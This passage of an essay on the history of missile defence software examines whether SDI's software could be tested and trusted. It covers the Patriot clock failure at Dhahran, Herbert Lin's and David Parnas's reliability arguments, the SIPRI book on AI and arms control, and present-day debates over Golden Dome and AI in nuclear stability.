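By 1989 the SDIO was considering Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small interceptors in orbit, each with its own computer. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), by the defence consultant Robert Jarrell, cites private estimates that the whole scheme would need only 700,000 lines of code. It also describes Delta 180, a 1986 SDIO experiment that tracked a rocket in space and destroyed it by collision. The software had about a million lines, took six months to write, and worked the first time. This is evidence that a team can write good interception software quickly, but weaker evidence that software could handle an attack by thousands of missiles, because the experimenters had chosen the target themselves.

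Jarrell wanted the Pentagon to test the software against many kinds of simulated attack. A program processes data the same way whether they come from sensors or a simulator, so it would behave in a test as it would in a war. Engineers could also insert errors deliberately to see whether the program recovered. Such testing is a good way to check how the program handles the simulated attacks, though Smith's objection about what programmers leave out still applies.

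He also accused the critics of a double standard, since the United States relies on nuclear missiles that it has never fired all at once. Martin Moore, who wrote software at Cape Canaveral for destroying rockets that fly off course, made a similar point in Neumann's forum. Fully testing that system would have meant blowing up a rocket, but he considered the risk of failure acceptably low. These are fair objections to anyone who demands a full-scale test of everything. But Moore's software dealt with American rockets that were not designed to deceive it, and a nuclear missile does not have to pick out its target from among decoys.

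The two sides were closer on human control. The Heritage Foundation said a commander would have to authorise the system to open fire and could shut it down. The Eastport Study Group thought commanders could also arm only some of the battle groups, to match the size of the attack. Parnas agreed at Stanford that a person would probably have time to make the overall decision to fire. Authorisation guards against a computer starting a battle by mistake, but it does not make the defence more likely to stop the missiles.

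### Whether simulation can stand in for war

The Eastport Study Group wrote that simulation, if more thorough than ever before, could "largely (but not completely) substitute for traditional testing". It wanted several independent simulators whose results could be checked against one another, and "red teams" to invent attacks. It also proposed feeding simulated data to satellites already in orbit, so that tests on the real equipment would continue for years.

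Such a programme would probably have found many coding errors and failures under heavy load, but it could not have revealed what Soviet decoys looked like. During Horning's visit to the panel, somebody suggested putting the software in orbit five or ten years before the weapons and watching how it behaved. The objection was that this would not test the modes that mattered.

A later dispute shows how this limits a test's value. A whistle-blower accused the contractor TRW of exaggerating how well its software could tell warheads from decoys. According to Bowyer, a review team found that the programs were well designed and worked properly, provided the Pentagon was right about which warheads and decoys the enemy was using. Tests of real interceptors had not shown whether they could cope with an enemy's decoys either. Bowyer quotes an assessment that six of 20 attempts over 15 years had hit a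 target in flight, and that none of the targets had used decoys or other countermeasures.

The Office of Technology Assessment had to judge in its study of SDI whether anyone could meet the software requirements. Both Parnas and Seitz sat on the study's advisory panel, and the agency held a workshop on the software in January 1987. Its 1988 report called dependable software "a formidable challenge" because realistic testing would be so difficult. It also concluded, in a passage the Heritage Foundation quotes, that there was a "significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. It arbitrarily defined catastrophic failure as a 90 per cent drop in performance.

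The agency based this on experience with large software systems such as the long-distance telephone network, which had become highly dependable only after extensive use and modification. McCarthy's comparison therefore counts against his own case. The example also partly answers Jarrell's complaint that the critics had only centralised systems in mind, since the telephone network is spread over many switching centres. But the agency was making a judgement, not calculating a probability. By "significant" it meant large enough to take seriously, and Jarrell was right that some newspapers had misreported this as a prediction that SDI would fail.

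### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot missile defence battery in the area had failed to track it. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, traced the failure to the system's clock.

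The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, as one third does in decimal, and the computer kept only 24 bits. Each tick therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds. The battery had been running for about 100 hours:

- 100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 ticks = 3,600,000 ticks
- 3,600,000 ticks × 0.000000095 seconds = about 0.34 seconds

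After detecting a missile, the radar predicts where it will appear next and searches only a small window around that point. The auditors calculated that the error had shifted the window by 687 metres, so the radar searched the wrong place and the computer dropped the target. After eight hours of running, the shift would have been only 55 metres.

Patriot's designers had expected crews to move it often and run it for a few hours at a time. Israeli users had noticed the problem two weeks before the attack on Dhahran. The Army had written a correction by the time of the attack, but it reached Dhahran the day after.

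This failure supports Parnas's point about repairs in the field, since the repair took days. It does not show that testing was hopeless, because no enemy trick was involved and a 100-hour simulation would probably have exposed the fault. It also does not settle the argument about independent units. The error disabled one battery without spreading to others, but any battery that had run the same software for as long would have had the same error.

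### Golden Dome

The same question applies to Golden Dome, the missile defence that President Trump ordered in January 2025. Like SDI's first phase, the order, *The Iron Dome for America*, calls for interceptors in space that can hit missiles during boost. In May 2025 Trump put the cost at about $175 billion and said it would be working in about three years.

Bowyer suggested that a defence against a handful of missiles might be easier to trust than SDI, because designers could give it far more capacity than it should ever need. Golden Dome cannot rely on spare capacity in this way, because the order covers attacks by "peer" adversaries as well as by small states. Its engineers have far more computing power for simulation than the Eastport panel had, but they cannot stage a mass attack with decoys they have never seen. The schedule also leaves little time for the years of rehearsal in orbit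 that the panel wanted.

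## What the SIPRI book said about software and strategic stability

Herbert Lin wrote the SIPRI book's chapter on computing for ballistic missile defence (BMD), "Software and systems issues in strategic defence". He was working on the subject before Parnas joined the SDIO's panel. In February 1985, as a research fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Lin circulated a draft called "Military software and BMD: an insoluble problem?" MIT issued the finished paper later that year under a plainer title.

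SIPRI's contents list gives the title of Lin's chapter but not its argument. The evidence for his views dates from 1985 and comes mainly from his articles in Scientific American and Technology Review, which Adams summarised five years later. Lin may have changed his mind by 1987, and SIPRI's description does not present the chapter as a reply to Parnas.

### Lin's case in 1985

Lin's Scientific American article, in Adams's summary, shows how hard it is to state what the software should do. Because other countries also have missiles, a program instructed to "shoot down Soviet missiles" needs a way to tell whose missile it has detected. Its designers also have to decide what it should do about a Soviet missile heading for East Germany. They have to think of every such case in advance, but there will be some that nobody foresees.

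Unlike the unknown decoys that worried Parnas, the East German case was one engineers could have settled by asking someone in authority, provided they thought of the question before the war. Other requirements depended on the enemy. At the Stanford debate in December 1985, according to the Arms-Discussion Digest, the physicist Richard Garwin described a trick he called anti-simulation. The Soviet Union could launch old rockets as decoys, program its real missiles to stagger in flight as the decoys did, and put live warheads on a few of the decoys. A rule to ignore the old rockets would then let warheads through.

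Lin's article also dealt with errors. Adams cites it for the estimate that each correction has a 5 to 50 per cent chance of introducing a new error, a wider range than the one Borning gave. Suppose a program starts with 1,000 errors and each repair has a probability p of creating another. On average, programmers need 1,000 ÷ (1 − p) repairs to clear them all, including those they add themselves:

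- At 5 per cent, 1,000 ÷ 0.95 = about 1,053 repairs
- At 50 per cent, 1,000 ÷ 0.5 = 2,000 repairs

Even at the bad end of the range, repair eventually works, although it takes twice the effort. But somebody has to find the errors first. Lin pointed out that errors in real-time software are hard to reproduce, and with SDI the worst of them might not have appeared until an attack.

Larger programs make this worse. Adams reproduces a projection by Ware Myers, from a 1986 issue of the magazine Computer, that a command system of a million lines would take about seven and a half years to become 99.9 per cent reliable, by which time the running total of errors would have passed 6,000. That total seems to count errors that programmers find and fix along the way, though Adams writes as if they would still be in the program. A later estimate put the first phase of SDI at 20.5 million lines, including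 14.5 million for the command centre. If errors grew only in proportion to length, programmers would have had more than 120,000 to deal with.

Lin's example on simulation was the military command network that slowed down in an exercise, which is a reason to simulate heavy loads rather than to distrust simulation. Adams has better evidence for distrust. Specialists at the Naval Research Laboratory told the Office of Technology Assessment that simulations built without access to the real equipment had led to many surprises.

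The defence also had to work the first time it was used. The New York Times (1985) quoted Lin in July as saying the basic lesson was that "no program works the first time". This is not literally true, since the software for the SDIO's Delta 180 experiment did, but there is good evidence for it as a rule about large systems. Some of that evidence comes from the telephone network. McCarthy had cited AT&T's switching program as a success, but designers and maintainers at AT&T's Bell Labs told Congress, in a letter that Adams quotes, that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it first joins the network, despite rigorous tests.

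The Office of Technology Assessment compared the telephone network and SDI on seven characteristics that make software dependable, including heavy use, a predictable environment and minor consequences from failure. The telephone network had all seven, while SDI lacked five. The agency could not yet judge whether SDI would have the other two, simple design and disciplined development.

Lin also saw that the parts of a defence might fail together. He raised the point in September 1985, three months before the Eastport Study Group published its case for independent battle groups. Martin Moore, the Cape Canaveral programmer, had posted a table of failure probabilities in Neumann's online forum, and Lin objected that it treated each platform's failures as independent. The exchange appears in *RISKS-1.10* (Shore, McCarthy and Moore, 1985). Moore conceded the point and calculated a second table,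 for 100 platforms of which one has already failed. If whatever fooled the first platform has a 70 per cent chance of fooling any other, there is about an even chance that 30 or more will respond correctly. At 90 per cent, that number falls to 10.

Even the second table understates the danger of total failure. Moore's figures are what one gets if, once the first platform has failed, the other 99 fail independently of one another. But a new method of hiding missiles would be more likely to work against nearly all the platforms or hardly any.

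### Whether Lin thought it impossible

The strongest wording attached to Lin's work appears beneath the title of his Scientific American article, where developing reliable software for such a defence "may be impossible". Magazine editors often write those lines. Lin's MIT draft phrased "an insoluble problem" as a question, and the finished paper dropped the phrase from its main title.

According to Adams, Lin said in Technology Review that SDI's supporters tended to answer claims of impossibility by listing earlier ones that had turned out wrong. Richard Lipton did this at Stanford that December. Lin replied that calling something impossible does not make it possible. He then asked how much confidence Americans should have in a system that no single person could understand and that nobody could certify as free of errors or test in operation. Judging from the record of other large systems,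 he thought the answer was "very little".

This is a claim about confidence, close to Parnas's. Neither argued that the software could not possibly work. In a letter to Computer, which Adams also quotes, Parnas wrote that the software would be good enough only if people knew its quality "with high confidence" beforehand. They differ mostly in firmness. Parnas said that nobody would ever be able to trust the software. Lin argued from how other large systems had performed, which leaves more room for better evidence to change the answer. In summarizing Lin's position, Adams also lists mathematical proof, alongside practical checks, as a successful way to establish reliability, whereas Parnas had rejected proof as a solution for SDI.

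Lin and Parnas both wrote to the journal *Science* about the Eastport report. Judging by the reply from Cohen and Seitz (1986) in *Star Wars Software*, Lin was concerned about "deterrence as the primary goal". Cohen and Seitz answered that their report used the word deterrence only three times, once in a quotation from the White House, and that proposing national policy was not their job. That describes their assignment fairly, but they had also concluded that engineers could develop adequate software, and whether software is adequate depends on the policy.

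### Din's two-sided argument

Later scholars, who treat the book as an important early work, describe Din as arguing that military artificial intelligence could undermine strategic stability through failures of control and accidental war, but could also strengthen arms control. The book's subtitle, *Weapons and Arms Control Applications of Advanced Computing*, which appears in a journal's *Book Review* (1989), gives weapons and arms control equal weight.

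"Artificial intelligence and disarmament" is a chapter by three Soviet authors, Gennady Kochetkov, Vladimir Averchev and Viktor Sergeev. SIPRI placed it next to Lin's, among the military and strategic chapters rather than those on arms control methods. This suggests that it deals more with the consequences of the technology than with tools for inspectors, but the title does not make clear whether the three expected the technology to help or hinder disarmament.

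Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour contributed "Verification and stability: A game-theoretic analysis". Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. It suits arms control because one government decides whether to obey a treaty while another decides whether to believe the evidence that it has. A simple example, not taken from the chapter, shows how such an analysis works. Suppose a government gains G by cheating undetected and loses L if inspectors catch it, which they do with probability p. Cheating pays on average when:

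(1 − p) × G > p × L

If the loss from being caught is four times the gain from cheating, a government can expect to lose by cheating once p, the probability of being caught, is above 20 per cent. Computers that sort satellite images or seismic records could raise p, so a treaty might hold even if inspectors miss most violations. The computers could also produce false alarms, and a government that keeps facing false accusations has less reason to stay in the treaty.

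Din's ARMCO-1 was an expert system for nuclear arms control, a subject that probably suited the method better than battle management did. Treaties consist largely of written rules, so a program about them need not depend on the specialists' rules of thumb that Parnas distrusted. The SALT II treaty of 1979, for example, counted every missile of a type that had been tested with multiple warheads as if it carried them. A program can apply such a rule and show its user which clause it relied on, and if it made a mistake, a person would usually have time to notice. It would be less help with a dispute over what a clause meant.

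### A first strike with 1,000 warheads

Negotiators would also have had to consider how missile defences affected each side's incentives. An invented example, again not from the book, shows how a partial defence can make a crisis more dangerous. Each side has 1,000 warheads, the level Garwin's Stanford proposal would have cut both countries to, and a defence that can stop 300.

- One side fires all 1,000. The other's defence stops 300, and 700 land.
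- A single warhead can destroy a missile that carries several, so suppose the victim has 200 warheads left.
- The victim fires those 200, and the attacker's defence stops them all.

In theory, the side that attacks first suffers no damage. If it waited and the other side struck first, 700 warheads would land on it. Both governments can work this out, and each knows that the other can. The defence is much too weak to stop a full attack but strong enough to stop what remains of an enemy's force after a first strike, so it gives both sides a reason to fire first.

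All of this assumes that the software works. The Office of Technology Assessment defined a catastrophic failure as a 90 per cent drop in performance. With such a failure, the defence would stop 30 warheads instead of 300. The attacker would then receive 170 of the 200 warheads fired in reply. If it waited and the other side struck first, it would receive 970. The table averages the results for working and failed software at different levels of doubt about a government's own software, assuming that a first strike always leaves the victim 200 warheads.

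| Chance that own software fails | Average warheads received after striking first | Average received if the enemy strikes first | Striking first looks better if the chance of an enemy attack is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 700 | 0% |
| 10% | 17 | 727 | 2.3% |
| 50% | 85 | 835 | 10.2% |

If the software were perfect, the slightest suspicion of an attack would be a reason to fire first. Doubt about the software raises the level of suspicion needed to justify firing first, so it restrains leaders in a crisis. The averages probably understate this restraint, because a leader whose software has a 10 per cent chance of failure faces a one-in-ten chance of 170 nuclear explosions, not a certain 17. But if both sides come to think an attack is likely, even serious doubt about the software will not remove the incentive to fire first.

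McCarthy relied on this kind of restraint. In the forum issue preserved by Shore and colleagues, he noted that earlier advances in weaponry had also given the other side a reason to attack before the new weapons were ready, but neither side had come close to doing so. He thought one reason was that governments could only estimate what an advance would achieve, so delay always looked better than war. He added that even if SDI worked very well, perhaps nobody could be sure of it, which was almost the same premise Parnas had used to argue against building it.

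At Stanford, according to the Arms-Discussion Digest, Parnas instead concluded from the uncertainty that Americans would keep their offensive weapons, while their opponents would have to plan as though the defence worked. In the same example, suppose a government wants to be sure of landing 100 warheads in retaliation and expects one in five of its warheads to survive a first strike. With no defence, it needs 500 warheads. Against a defence that might stop 300, it needs 400 survivors, so it will want 2,000 warheads whether or not the software would really have worked.

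McCarthy's argument is about the immediate decision whether to start a war, while Parnas's is about what to build over the next ten years, and both are plausible. Untrustworthy software could make a sudden attack less tempting and still leave both countries with more warheads.

The SDIO had tests meant to rule out such an arms race. Major Simon Worden, science adviser to its director, told the Stanford audience that a system would have to be stable in a crisis and lead to fewer nuclear weapons. Destroying a warhead also had to cost less than adding one or finding a way around the defence. Worden said the office expected a cost advantage of about ten to one. That ratio depends on how many warheads the defence destroys. A 90 per cent drop in performance would wipe out a tenfold advantage, so nobody could apply the cost test with confidence until the argument about software was settled.

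### AI and nuclear stability now

SIPRI researchers have recently returned to several of these concerns, though machine learning has largely replaced expert systems. Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues warned in 2020 that a nuclear power might take destabilising steps merely because it believed a rival's AI could threaten its ability to retaliate. Parnas made a similar point at Stanford when he said that opponents would have to assume SDI would work. In 2025 Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer examined how AI in conventional forces, such as software that advises commanders, could also affect the risk of nuclear escalation.

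Governments have addressed Din's worry about losing control, at least in principle. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not specify how far a leader may rely on software for the warnings and advice behind that decision. Their statement also does not cover missile defences, whose operators may have no time to approve each shot.

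Din's hopes for arms control are now harder to realize because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026. Computers examine satellite images far better than they did in 1987, but the two countries no longer have treaty limits on strategic warheads to verify.
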